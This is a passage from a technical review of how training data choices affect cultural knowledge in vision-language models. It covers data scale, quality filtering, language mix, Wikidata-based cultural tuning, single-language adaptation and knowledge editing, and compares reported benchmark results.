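Wang and colleagues collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web without filtering them by language or quality, then drew random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion. They trained each model on one of these three datasets for 100 billion examples in total, which meant going through the largest once, the middle one 10 times or the smallest 100 times. This kept computation equal and varied only the number of distinct examples.

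They trained encoders in three sizes. The table gives accuracy for the two larger ones, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, after training on 1 billion, 10 billion or 100 billion distinct examples.

| Test | ViT-L/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8 / 70.3 / 71.5 | 70.4 / 74.4 / 75.1 |
| COCO, finding the caption | 50.3 / 52.8 / 54.7 | 51.4 / 58.0 / 57.5 |
| Landmarks | 49.6 / 53.6 / 54.3 | 51.9 / 59.9 / 61.2 |
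| Dollar Street objects | 49.8 / 51.9 / 51.0 | 50.0 / 51.4 / 52.6 |
| Dollar Street geo-localization | 36.4 / 35.9 / 41.7 | 35.4 / 40.9 / 46.3 |
| Finding the Telugu caption | 3.9 / 23.3 / 30.3 | 3.6 / 26.9 / 34.7 |

Increasing the pretraining data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs did not significantly change performance on Western benchmarks taken together (p = 0.9), but it significantly improved performance on the cultural ones (p = 0.002). Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to rare cultural concepts, which may appear often enough for a model to learn them only in a very large dataset.

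However, most of the cultural improvement was in geo-localization. Landmark accuracy rose by about a point, about as much as ImageNet accuracy did, and Dollar Street object recognition rose for one of these two encoders and fell for the other. The extra data seems to have helped the encoders tell places apart more than it helped them recognize landmarks and objects.

There is also a problem with the main geo-localization result. Wang and colleagues tested the models at several points during training, starting at 3 billion examples. At that point, neither the 10-billion nor the 100-billion dataset had produced any repeats, and one is a random sample of the other, so the models should have performed about equally. They did on ImageNet and in Telugu. But on Dollar Street geo-localization, the models trained on the larger dataset were already ahead:

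| Encoder | Lead after 3 billion examples | Lead after 100 billion examples |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 3.4 points | 3.7 points |
| ViT-L/16 | 2.4 points | 5.8 points |
| ViT-H/14 | 5.8 points | 5.4 points |

Repetition can't explain the early lead, because no examples had been repeated yet. Random variation between training runs is also an unlikely cause, because scores on this test varied by less than a point between seeds in the earlier study. The datasets may have differed in some way that the description doesn't mention, so perhaps only part of the rise from 35.9% to 41.7% came from having more distinct examples.

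The Telugu results are more convincing. The models performed about equally at first, and the one trained on the largest dataset did better only as the smaller datasets began to repeat. Telugu accounts for about 0.036% of the web pages, which suggests roughly 360,000 pairs in the smallest dataset, 3.6 million in the middle one and 36 million in the largest. Showing a model the same roughly 360,000 pairs 100 times taught it very little about matching Telugu captions to images.

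Increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion examples had no consistent effect on the income gap. On Dollar Street, the gap went from 29.9 to 29.0 points for the smallest encoder, from 29.8 to 30.4 for ViT-L and from 33.0 to 32.1 for ViT-H. Wang and colleagues describe disparity as improving, which fits the regional results better than the income results. On GeoDE, the gap between the best and worst regions narrowed for all three encoders, from 5.5 to 4.4 points, 4.0 to 2.8 and 3.0 to 2.7, respectively. For ViT-L, accuracy rose from 91.8% to 93.5% for Africa and from 95.8% to 96.2% for Europe. For the smallest encoder, part of the narrowing came from a drop in accuracy for Europe.

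### Quality filters

Web data is noisy, so developers often keep only the image-text pairs that an existing model scores as good matches. Wang and colleagues tested this filtering with three datasets of 5 billion pairs: a random English sample, English pairs selected by CLIP, and pairs selected by a classifier they had trained on web data. The results are for ViT-L encoders that processed 30 billion examples.

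| Test | Random English | CLIP filter | Other filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7% | 76.1% | 73.6% |
| COCO, finding the caption | 63.0% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Landmarks | 55.8% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| Dollar Street objects | 50.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Dollar Street geo-localization | 27.5% | 17.2% | 12.2% |
| GeoDE geo-localization, country | 31.2% | 21.8% | 13.2% |

CLIP filtering improved the Western scores slightly but cut geo-localization accuracy by about 10 points. Because the random sample was also in English, the drop can't be due to language. The filter must have removed pairs that help an encoder distinguish places, perhaps because their captions contain names that CLIP can't match to images. This makes it more plausible that the CLIP filter in Pangea's cultural pipeline removed useful examples too.

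The other filter reduced performance on landmarks and geo-localization even more, but gave the best results on Dollar Street objects. Performance on everyday objects and on named places evidently depends on different parts of the data, and an average of "cultural" scores can hide this.

The CLIP filter also narrowed the income gap, from 32.7 to 30.1 points, but only because accuracy fell more for the richest group (from 65.7% to 62.2%) than for poorer households (from 33.0% to 32.1%).

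Pouget and colleagues also found that filtering both datasets for quality did not make English-only data equivalent to global data. They used a filter trained on global data, which removed about 60% of the pairs, and trained one model on each filtered dataset. The model trained on translated global data still led by 2.5 points on landmarks and 2.2 on Dollar Street objects, though it trailed by 0.6 on ImageNet.

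### Upsampling rare languages

Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu together make up 0.8% of the 100-billion-example dataset. Wang and colleagues raised each to 1% of the training examples, leaving 93% for the original mixture. With a ViT-L encoder, average retrieval accuracy for the seven languages rose from 25.0% to 29.9%, while the average for the better-supported languages fell only from 54.6% to 54.3%.

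The benefit varied a great deal between languages. Accuracy at finding the Swahili caption for an image rose from 20.5% to 34.2%, but for Hindi it stayed at about 36.5%. Hindi already had 0.27% of the data, so its share increased only about fourfold. Maori's share rose from 0.001% to 1%, so training repeated each Maori pair about 1,000 times. Even so, accuracy at finding the image for a Maori caption rose only from 0.4% to 3.8%. Upsampling can increase a language's influence on the model, but it can't add photographs or words that the dataset lacks.

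The average score over six cultural tests rose by only 0.7 points with the largest dataset and fell slightly with the two smaller ones. Among these tests, geo-localization by country improved by 4.5 points on GeoDE and fell by about a point on Dollar Street.

### Does English performance have to suffer?

Other researchers have found different results on whether global data lowers English scores. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) started with 128 million unfiltered image-text pairs from the web, about a third of them in English. They translated all the captions into English, used a filtering model to select the best-matching image-text pairs, and trained a small CLIP model on those pairs. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and on GeoDE's worst region.

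| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered English captions | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 66.6% |
| Filtered original captions, all languages | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| The same images, with translated captions | 25.6 million | 30.4% | 66.8% |
| Captions translated first, then filtered | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Both filtered sets together | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 72.5% |

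Translating the captions after filtering made the model slightly worse. Translating them before filtering made it better, because the filter then kept many non-English pairs that it would otherwise have rejected. The improvement therefore came from selecting different images and captions rather than from having all the text in one language. This experiment independently supports the claim that English-centred filtering removes useful data, although the models were much smaller than Google's.

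Here global data also improved ImageNet performance, probably because good English pairs were scarce. A model that processes 128 million examples from a set of 16 million English pairs goes through the set eight times, so adding pairs from elsewhere replaces repetitions. WebLI, by contrast, has billions of English pairs, so in Pouget and colleagues' experiment global pairs replaced English pairs the model had not yet processed.

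Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, avoided this competition by increasing the total number of examples in proportion to the added non-English data. They also replaced the filtering model with a method based on counting. For each language, they listed words and titles from Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary-like database of concepts, and counted how many captions contained each one. A concept that appeared fewer than t times kept all its pairs. A more common concept kept each pair with probability:

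t ÷ number of matching captions

Chuang and colleagues capped the number of image-text pairs kept for each term. The English-only predecessor used a threshold of 170,000, at which a term with 1.7 million matches would keep about a tenth of its pairs. A single threshold would suit large languages but let common concepts crowd out rare ones in small languages, so they set a separate threshold for each language that made rare concepts supply about 6% of matches in every language.

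The worldwide data raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-H/14 encoder from 80.5% to 81.3%, but English performance still fell with the smaller ViT-L/14. The drop in English performance therefore seems to depend on model size and the amount of training, and a large enough model can avoid it. The larger encoder also scored 57.4% on CVQA. Romero and colleagues measured 43% for the original CLIP with English questions, but the models differ in size and the scoring may also differ.

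Following the advice in *No Filter*, Tschannen and colleagues took 90% of their training pairs from English web pages and 10% from non-English ones. Compared with the original SigLIP at the same size, their ViT-L model improved from 56.7% to 64.5% on landmarks and from 18.8% to 26.8% on Dollar Street geo-localization. It also improved on ImageNet, but the income gap fell by less than a point. They also changed the training objectives, adding captioning and other tasks, so the data mixture may explain only some of the improvement.

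Their results include an exception among encoders slightly larger than ViT-L, where the original, English-trained SigLIP scored 74.1% on landmarks, compared with about 66% for SigLIP 2 and only 57.5% for the multilingual SigLIP. An English-trained encoder can therefore be the best at naming landmarks around the world. The original SigLIP scored 17 points higher than the English-trained ViT-L, which is more than the small difference in size would normally produce, so its training data probably differed in other ways. English web pages also describe many foreign landmarks. On geo-localization, the same encoder scored 5 to 6 points below SigLIP 2 and about the same as the multilingual SigLIP.

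### From encoders to models that write answers

These experiments test encoders by having them match, sort or locate images. In a VLM that writes answers, a gain in the encoder can disappear at a later stage.

Wang and colleagues put their ViT-L encoders into PaliGemma, a Google VLM with about 3 billion parameters, and tuned the whole system on a range of tasks. A hundredfold increase in the encoders' distinct training examples had almost no effect on the average score. When the encoder was frozen during PaliGemma's pretraining, the average was 75.1 for 1 billion examples, 73.7 for 10 billion and 75.3 for 100 billion. When the encoder was trained too, the averages were 73.6, 72.7 and 73.9.

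Most of those tasks, such as reading documents, counting objects and answering questions about everyday photographs, don't require cultural knowledge. MaRVL is the main exception, and its scores stayed between 76 and 77 in every condition. Tuning on each task separately may also have hidden differences between the encoders. Tschannen and colleagues ran a similar test with SigLIP 2 and a Gemma language model. At ViT-L size, replacing the original SigLIP with SigLIP 2 raised scores on questions about text in images from 51.9 to 57.3, but raised caption scores across 35 languages only from 39.0 to 39.7. A better encoder can help a VLM, but these tests don't show that it helps with cultural questions. A direct test would put Pouget and colleagues' three kinds of encoder into the same VLM and compare the results on CVQA.

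We can therefore only infer what the experiments imply for LLaVA and Pangea-7B. Both start from CLIP. If CLIP resembles the English-only SigLIP models, its output probably separates non-Western places and landmarks less well than that of a globally trained encoder. The first LLaVA kept its encoder frozen, so the encoder could not have improved. Pangea's encoder was trained further, but on only about 6 million examples, while the English-first SigLIP models that partly caught up on landmarks needed about 1.7 billion global pairs. Pangea's detailed captions and answers may teach more per example than web captions do, but they seem unlikely to have made up for the whole difference. If Pangea and LLaVA-NeXT inherited the same weakness, the encoder can't explain Pangea's lead on cultural questions, so the language model and the instruction data are more likely sources.

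For Qwen2.5-VL, the implication is less clear. Its encoder was first trained on DataComp, whose share of English depends on how it is filtered. Nguyen and colleagues found that only a third of an unfiltered DataComp pool was in English, but that English dominated the pairs that scored best with the usual filters. The Qwen Team's selection could resemble either the unfiltered pool or the mostly English subset. The team also continued to train the encoder on trillions of tokens, far more than English-first SigLIP models needed to catch up on landmarks. This training offered a much better opportunity to correct any initial weaknesses in the encoder than LLaVA's or Pangea's did.

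## Experiments that change the language model or the instruction data

After the vision encoder distinguishes one festival from another, the language model still has to supply the name and meaning. To find out how much this depends on training, researchers have kept the encoder fixed and changed the language model's pretraining text, the languages of the instructions or the subjects they cover. Studies of instruction data often don't control for the extra training a finished model gets when it is tuned on cultural data, so its scores may rise for reasons unrelated to culture. A fair test needs a second model that had the same amount of training on other data.

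### Replacing the language model

Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, built LLaVA-style models that differed mainly in their language model. This was either Llama 2, whose pretraining text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese, or Baichuan 2, which was pretrained on a balanced mix of the two languages. Both have 7 billion parameters and were pretrained on about 2 trillion tokens. All the models used the same CLIP encoder, images, and LLaVA captions and instructions, with the text either in English or machine-translated into Chinese.

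The tests covered two objective tasks and one subjective one:

- naming household objects in Dollar Street photographs;
- answering multiple-choice questions, with A-OKVQA (a test based on COCO photographs) for the United States and CVQA for China;
- naming the emotion that a work of art evokes, scored against the answers of English-speaking or Chinese-speaking annotators.

The measure of bias is a ratio, where 1 means equal accuracy:

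Western bias = accuracy on the Western part ÷ accuracy on the East Asian part

In the table, each model received its image training and its test questions in the same language.

| Test | Llama 2, English | Baichuan 2, English | Llama 2, Chinese | Baichuan 2, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects | 1.13 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| Questions about images | 1.48 | 1.45 | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| Emotions in art | 2.20 | 1.98 | 1.82 | 1.16 |
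| Art that pleased one group and upset the other | 3.45 | 2.71 | 2.47 | 1.23 |

The bilingual language model had its largest effect on art, especially in Chinese. It also reduced the bias on questions about images, but only in Chinese. In that language, accuracy on questions about China rose from 34.1% with Llama 2 to 47.6% with Baichuan 2, while accuracy on questions about the United States rose from 51.0% to 55.5%. Results for household objects did not improve significantly in either language.

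The evidence is much stronger for art than for factual questions, where the reduction from 1.50 to 1.17 is only just significant (p = 0.044). In a comparison using more countries in each region, that reduction was smaller and not significant (p = 0.218). For art, the reduction in English was significant overall, but not for the works that divided the two groups (p = 0.081).

The ratios for questions about images also exaggerate the models' difficulty with China. The Western questions use COCO photographs, the same source as LLaVA's instructions, while the Chinese questions come from a different benchmark and may be harder. This mismatch affects every ratio in the row, so it matters less when comparing language models.

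The two models had equivalent image training, so extra tuning can't explain the results. The experiment isolates the effect of the choice of language model, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the language of the pretraining text, because Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 also differ in vocabulary, in their developers' tuning and in the other contents of their pretraining text.

These results make it more plausible that Pangea-7B outperforms LLaVA-NeXT on local-language questions partly because of its language model, Qwen2. The evidence is weaker for English questions, where Baichuan 2 hardly reduced the gap.

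### When prompts in the local language help

Ananthram and colleagues also tested six existing models, including LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL and mBLIP. Nearly all did better on the Western part of each test. Asking the models in Chinese instead of English reduced the bias in only 15 of 30 comparisons. One of those reductions is meaningless because the model, a version of LLaVA-1.5, identified fewer than 1% of the objects in either region when asked in Chinese.

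The effect of switching from English to Chinese seems to depend on how much Chinese the language model learned from text. On the questions about images, LLaVA-1.5's bias rose from 1.01 in English to 1.32 in Chinese, while the bias of Qwen-VL, a bilingual model, fell from 1.23 to 1.07.

The purpose-built models allow a cleaner comparison. Some of them received image training in both languages, so the language of the question can change while the model stays the same. With Baichuan 2, asking in Chinese raised accuracy on questions about China from 38.3% to 43.4%. With Llama 2, it lowered accuracy from 36.3% to 30.5%, even though that model was trained on the same Chinese captions and instructions. A few hundred thousand translated examples evidently could not replace large amounts of Chinese text.

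The ratio can also fall partly because a model's answers get worse. For the Baichuan 2 models trained in one language, the ratio on questions about images fell from 1.45 in English to 1.17 in Chinese. About half of that fall came from better answers about China, and the other half came from a drop in accuracy on the United States, from 62.0% to 55.5%. On art, by contrast, the Chinese version agreed more often with both groups of annotators.

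After bilingual image training, Baichuan 2 had a bias of 3.39 on art when asked in English, compared with 1.98 after English-only training. When asked in Chinese, its bias was about the same after either kind of training. Training in both languages seems to have tied each language more closely to the views of its speakers, which may suit people who ask in Chinese but not Chinese people who ask in English.

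Ananthram and colleagues examined the models with the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate vectors into the words they most resemble. When Llama 2 wrote Chinese, the decoded words were almost all English. Baichuan 2's were a mixture, with about 17,300 English and 10,100 Chinese words in one of the later layers. This fits the idea that Llama 2 relies on English associations even when it writes in Chinese. But Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 items, compared with Baichuan 2's 125,000, so it probably contains fewer Chinese words for the method to find.

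### How much English to keep

Yue and colleagues tested how much of Pangea's instruction data should be in English. They took 500,000 of their translated examples and varied the English share, dividing the rest equally among 17 other languages. The average multilingual score peaked at 38.7% when 40% of the data was in English. It was lower with no English and fell sharply when all the data was in English.

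Because the number of examples was constant, more training can't explain the peak. But all the examples were translations of the same kind of English data, so the experiment tests the effect of the balance of languages and not of Pangea's cultural examples.

Geigle, Schneider and colleagues (2025) ran a larger set of experiments on the same question in *Centurio*. They combined a frozen SigLIP encoder with Phi 3.5, a 3.8-billion-parameter language model, and tuned it on about 770,000 examples adapted from LLaVA-NeXT's data. They machine-translated part of the data into 99 other languages. They tested 13 tasks and 43 languages, sorting the languages into five groups by how much data exists for them. The table gives average scores, including the mean of the five groups.

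| English share | Lowest-resource group | Highest-resource group | Mean of five groups | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.1 | 31.7 | 27.4 | 48.9 |
| 10% | 18.1 | 32.5 | 28.0 | 50.1 |
| 25% | 19.7 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 50.3 |
| 50% | 19.3 | 34.4 | 29.2 | 52.6 |
| 75% | 18.5 | 34.6 | 28.7 | 54.1 |
| 90% | 15.9 | 34.1 | 27.1 | 54.8 |
| 100% | 14.4 | 28.5 | 24.3 | 53.6 |

The two studies agree quite well, as both find a broad peak in the middle and a sharp drop when all the data is in English. The agreement is even closer than it looks from the percentages, because Geigle and colleagues left images containing text, about a fifth of the data, in English throughout. Their 25% therefore corresponds to about 40% of all the data, and their 50% to about 60%. For the same reason, they never tested a mixture with almost no English, which may be why their scores fall only slightly at the low end.

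The sharp drop at 100% occurs because a model tuned only on English tends to answer in English. When Geigle and colleagues asked such a model for captions in other languages, it used the right language 6% of the time for the highest-resource group and less than 3% for the others. A model tuned on a mixture of all 100 languages did so 98% of the time for the highest-resource group and 73% for the lowest.

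On tasks where the language of the answer doesn't matter, the benefit was much smaller. Scores for the highest-resource group stayed at about 43% whether the data was English-only or covered 100 languages, while those for the lowest-resource group rose from 33.0% to 36.1%. Replying in the wrong language probably also contributes to the drop in Pangea's experiment, whose tests include captions and open-ended answers. A model can therefore score higher on multilingual tests because it has learned which language to reply in, without learning anything new about the pictures.

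English matters less in the captioning stage that comes before instruction tuning. Geigle and colleagues kept the instruction data fixed and trained on 1.3 million detailed captions, of which 100%, 50% or 1% were in English. Reducing the English share from 100% to 1% raised the second-lowest group's score from 33.3 to 38.9 and barely changed the English score, which fell from 55.2 to 55.1.

### How many languages to include

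Geigle and colleagues also kept the English share constant and increased the number of other languages from 6 to 99. This reduced the data for each of the original six, all high-resource, from about 51,000 examples to about 3,100. The average score for those six languages went from 34.0 to 34.4. The English score went from 53.7 to 52.6, and the lowest-resource group gained almost 3 points.

Yue and colleagues compared each language's share of PangeaIns with Pangea's performance in that language. They found a nearly linear relationship for widely spoken languages. For low-resource languages, small increases in share went with disproportionately large gains in performance.

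The results for low-resource languages are compatible, since both studies suggest that a small amount of data helps a lot. The results for widely spoken languages conflict. The evidence from *Centurio* is stronger because Geigle and colleagues changed the amount of data for the same languages and kept the language model fixed. Yue and colleagues compared different languages within one finished model. Languages with more data in PangeaIns probably also had more text in Qwen2's pretraining, and either could explain their better scores.

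The experiments by Geigle and colleagues don't show that a few thousand examples are enough for a model to learn about a culture. Nearly all their non-English data was machine-translated, and they state that they did not try to teach the model about the countries where people speak the languages. They point out that a model could learn about those countries from English sources, including Wikipedia.

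Their final models can be roughly compared with Pangea. The better one, built on Qwen2.5, averaged 51.6 across 14 multilingual tasks, compared with 48.2 for Pangea, but Pangea led on CVQA by 55.2% to 52.9%. Pangea's cultural examples may explain that lead, but the two models also differ in encoder and language model, and the Qwen2.5 model came within 2.3 points without being tuned on any dedicated cultural data.

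### Building cultural questions from Wikidata

Pangea's cultural data started with web images. Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, started instead with Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and things. Their dataset, CulturalGround, has about 22 million questions and answers in 39 languages, covering 42 countries. They built it in five steps:

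1. They selected entities that Wikidata connects to one of the countries through any of 76 properties, such as place of birth or cultural heritage status. This gave about 3 million people, places, foods, objects and institutions.
2. They downloaded up to three images of each from Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons.
3. They filled in question templates for each property and language. A template might ask "Where was this person born?", and the answer would combine the person's name with the birthplace in Wikidata. Another asked what the image showed.
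4. Language models, including Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B, rewrote the questions and answers to sound more natural. They had to keep the entity's name out of the question, so that answering would require the image.
5. VLMs from the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 families removed examples in which the image didn't match the text.

The facts have a firmer basis than those in PangeaIns, where Gemini wrote the answers from its own captions. But during rewriting, the language model is also asked to add background to each answer, and that background doesn't come from Wikidata. Like Pangea's CLIP filter, the last step may remove good examples of things the filtering model doesn't recognise.

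Wikidata's coverage is also uneven. Nyandwi and colleagues note that countries with a higher GDP, such as Japan, tend to have more entities and images. To stop famous subjects from dominating, they limited the number of properties used for each entity to the median for its country. This reduces the number of questions about famous subjects, but it can't add subjects that are missing from Wikidata.

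CulturalPangea is Pangea-7B further trained on 13 million of these examples and 5 million multiple-choice versions. The training mix also included 5.8 million examples from PangeaIns to preserve the model's general skills. Training updated the connector and language model but left the encoder frozen.

### What the five-point gain consists of

CulturalPangea scored 5.0 points higher than Pangea-7B on average across seven multilingual tests.

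| Test | What it measures | Pangea-7B | CulturalPangea | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVQA | Cultural questions | 56.9 | 59.1 | 2.2 |
| MaRVL | Statements about pairs of images | 78.7 | 80.3 | 1.6 |
| ALM-bench | Cultural and general questions | 59.9 | 63.5 | 3.6 |
| MERLIN | Recognising named entities | 66.0 | 81.1 | 15.1 |
| MaXM | Questions about images | 53.3 | 53.9 | 0.6 |
| M3Exam | School exam questions | 42.0 | 46.7 | 4.7 |
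| XM100 | Captions | 29.7 | 36.9 | 7.2 |

MERLIN accounts for much of the average:

all seven tests: 35.0 ÷ 7 = 5.0 points

without MERLIN: 19.9 ÷ 6 ≈ 3.3 points

CVQA, MaRVL and ALM-bench: 7.4 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.5 points

MERLIN is also the test most similar to the training data, in which many examples require the model to identify an entity. Nyandwi and colleagues added 90,000 examples from another dataset specifically to improve entity recognition.

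Scores on the three tests of cultural understanding improved by 2.5 points on average, less than the 4.2 points for MaXM, M3Exam and XM100, which aren't mainly about culture. If cultural facts were the main source of improvement, the cultural tests would probably have improved more. Some of the gain probably comes from practice with multilingual questions and multiple-choice formats.

The results for individual languages raise the same doubt. On ALM-bench, the largest gains were for low-resource languages, including 15.0 points for Sinhala and 9.1 for Irish. But 17 languages that CulturalGround doesn't cover also gained 3.3 points on average, close to the 3.6-point gain in the main ALM-bench result. Nyandwi and colleagues interpret this as knowledge carrying over between languages, but longer training on any large multilingual dataset might also produce such gains.

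The comparison can't separate these explanations. CulturalPangea trained on about 24 million examples, four times the size of PangeaIns, and Pangea-7B had trained on each of them at most once. Nyandwi and colleagues also merged the parameters of five versions saved during training, which added about 0.8 points to the average. A control would give Pangea-7B the same amount of further training on questions without cultural content, then merge its saved versions in the same way.

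On CVQA, CulturalPangea also remained about 10 points behind Llama 3.2, which Nyandwi and colleagues measured at 69.6%. Llama 3.2's score depends heavily on the protocol, however, since Yue and colleagues measured it at 61.4% in local languages and Geigle and colleagues at 38.8%. Pangea's score varied by only 2 points across the three studies.

### Are facts about named things cultural understanding?

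Recognising things is a necessary part of cultural understanding. A model that can't tell one shrine from another can't explain what people do there.

Most of what people know about their own culture isn't a property of a named entity. Wikidata can supply a temple's location and religion, but it is less likely to include when visitors should take off their shoes or why a joke about the temple would offend them. Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge that their data focuses on facts about entities and doesn't represent social norms, dialects and implicit values well.

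Their results by subject fit this limitation. ALM-bench accuracy on heritage rose from 64.4% to 71.8%, a relative improvement of 11.5%, and food improved by 9.2%. Festivals improved by only 0.7% and religion by 2.1%. A building in a photograph usually has its own Wikidata entry, but the meaning of what people are doing in a festival photograph depends on the occasion. Festivals were also among the hardest subjects for commercial models in GIMMICK.

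Other attempts at cultural tuning have had mixed results. According to *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025), tuning on CultureVerse, another cultural dataset, helps across cultures without harming general performance. In *The Culture Funnel* (2026), further tuning of an already tuned model on culture-rich data had effects on five multilingual measures that ranged from a gain of 0.2 points in accuracy to a loss of 5.0. One possible reason is that cultural datasets are often small, so a model can overfit to them and forget other skills. Nyandwi and colleagues had far more data and kept mixing in general examples, but their model's general scores still dipped by 2 to 3% early in training before recovering.

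### Adapting a model to one language

A developer interested in one country can tune a model on a single language. The Romanian results are unusually informative because the test separates cultural questions from other questions about the same pictures.

Masala, Leordeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Înțelegi românește?*, tuned several open models on about 3.1 million examples, mostly machine-translated from English. They also translated text inside some of the images and added scanned pages from Romanian documents. The average score of a version of LLaVA-NeXT built on Llama 3 rose from 38.7 to 56.1 across 19 tests in Romanian.

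One of the tests, HoraVQA, has 580 questions that seven Romanian speakers wrote about 232 pictures of Romanian life. They marked which questions required knowledge of Romania, such as one about the meaning of a 19th-century painting, and which didn't, such as one about how many people a picture shows. The table gives scores before and after tuning.

| Model | Cultural questions | Other questions |
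|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama 3, 8B) | 37.5 → 40.6 | 44.7 → 57.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 43.7 → 48.1 | 49.6 → 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.7 → 51.1 | 56.2 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 43.8 → 46.7 | 58.8 → 63.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.4 → 49.2 | 55.9 → 57.7 |

On average, the tuned models gained only 1.7 points on the cultural questions, compared with 8.6 on the others. With 329 cultural questions, no single model's gain on them is clearly larger than chance, but all five models gained more on the other questions. Training on translated data improved the models' handling of Romanian questions and answers much more than their knowledge of Romania.

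*Semantic and Expressive Variations in Image Captions Across Languages* (Ye, 2025) found that captions generated in several languages mentioned about 22% more objects than captions in one language. Models trained on captions in one language also did best on that language's test. Translating an English caption into Romanian reproduces none of these differences.

Larger models scored higher on questions about Romanian culture. Without any Romanian tuning, Gemma 3 12B scored 57.7, 8 points above the 4-billion-parameter version. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 52.4, about 9 points above the 2-billion version. Tuning the smaller Gemma on Romanian did not improve its score on these questions.

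Some of Masala and colleagues' other experiments come closer than the before-and-after comparison to separating the effect of Romanian from that of 3.1 million more examples. They trained LLaVA-NeXT on the same examples with the text in the images either translated into Romanian or left in English. Translation raised the average score from 54.3 to 56.1 with the same amount of training. Removing the examples that teach text reading lowered scores in every category, including culture, but it also cut the data by about a quarter, so less training may explain part of the drop.

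Replacing Llama 3 with a version already adapted to Romanian changed the average by only about 0.1 points. This differs from the results for Chinese, but Llama 3 was already fairly good at Romanian, whereas Llama 2 had learned very little Chinese. The Romanian version had also been trained only on texts of up to 1,024 tokens, and a single image can take up more than that.

The image-text experiments left open whether an encoder with more global training helps a VLM answer cultural questions. Masala and colleagues provide some relevant evidence, having trained the same model with CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. The multilingual SigLIP 2 did slightly worse than SigLIP on the cultural tests, and neither improved on CLIP overall. The encoders also differ in design, and several of the tests depend partly on reading text, at which CLIP was much better. Still, the results are some evidence that wider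 language coverage in the encoder doesn't automatically lead to better cultural answers.

In *Annotation-Efficient Vision-Language Model Adaptation to the Polish Language Using the LLaVA Framework*, Statkiewicz, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues (2026) combined Polish language models with the SigLIP 2 image encoder and trained them on about 2 million instruction examples, 85% of them in Polish. Most of the examples were translations, but 390,000 came from Polish Wikipedia images with human-written captions. They report a 9.5% improvement over LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B on a Polish version of MMBench.

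The language model, the encoder and the data all changed at once, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. MMBench is also a poor test of Polish culture, since it is a translation of an English test. Linguists who reviewed it found that about 3% of the questions depended on foreign cultures or languages. On PoVisLE, which tests knowledge of Poland, one of these models scored slightly below a general Qwen model of similar size.

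### Knowing about something without recognising it

A model may lack facts about a festival, or it may know them but fail to connect them with a picture of it. *NormViz* (2026) finds both problems, along with difficulty perceiving cultural content. Each problem needs a different remedy. More text could supply missing facts but might do little for visual recognition.

Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, tested separately whether models could describe a cultural concept from its name alone and whether they could name it from an image. Their benchmark, CulturalBind, covers 1,090 concepts, such as dishes, instruments and festivals, with 3,216 images. The models then answered factual questions that either named the concept or replaced its name with an image and a phrase such as "this wind instrument".

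| Model | Describes it from its name | Names it from an image | Facts, given the name | Facts, given the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 56.2 | 34.6 | 32.4 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4 | 36.3 | 47.1 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.2 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 21.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8 | 43.1 | 52.2 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 44.6 | 67.7 | 40.2 |

The models could describe many concepts that they couldn't recognise. The larger Qwen3-VL model scored 21 points higher than the smaller one on describing concepts but less than 2 points higher on recognising them. The gap between description and recognition is an imprecise measure, because giving a short definition may be easier than finding the exact name. The two columns of factual questions make a fairer comparison, and they also show a gap for every model. However, GPT-5.2's gap of 27.5 points is probably too large, because Nikandrou and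 colleagues removed the questions that it could answer without the image.

These results seem hard to reconcile with the finding that a language model trained on more Chinese text gives better answers about Chinese pictures. The type of question may explain the difference. Each CVQA question comes with four possible answers, so a model that has learned what each one looks like can rule some out, even if it couldn't name the object without them.

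CulturalGround's approach suits the recognition problem, because it repeatedly pairs images with names. A cheaper alternative is knowledge editing, which makes a small change to a model's parameters to correct a particular error. To teach a model the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, an editor might use one photograph, the question "What is this instrument called?" and the correct answer. Nikandrou and colleagues then check whether the edited model:

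- recognises other nadaswarams in other photographs;
- connects the picture with facts about the instrument, such as where people play it at weddings;
- can describe the instrument's appearance without an image;
- still answers unrelated questions as before.

The tested editing methods usually corrected the error itself. But the edited models seldom connected the new name with information they had already learned, and performance fell quickly as the number of edits grew. Each edit concerns a single concept, so additional general training can't explain the successes. The failures suggest that a model can learn to label a picture without being able to use the associated knowledge.

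Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and looks up information when someone asks a question. Nikandrou and colleagues see it as a complement to tuning and editing. Their results suggest that supplying the right name could by itself help a good deal, since all the models answered more factual questions correctly when given the name than when given only the picture. But the retrieval system would first have to match the photograph to the right page, which it would fail to do if it mistook a nadaswaram for an oboe.

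## Experiments that change the image or the question

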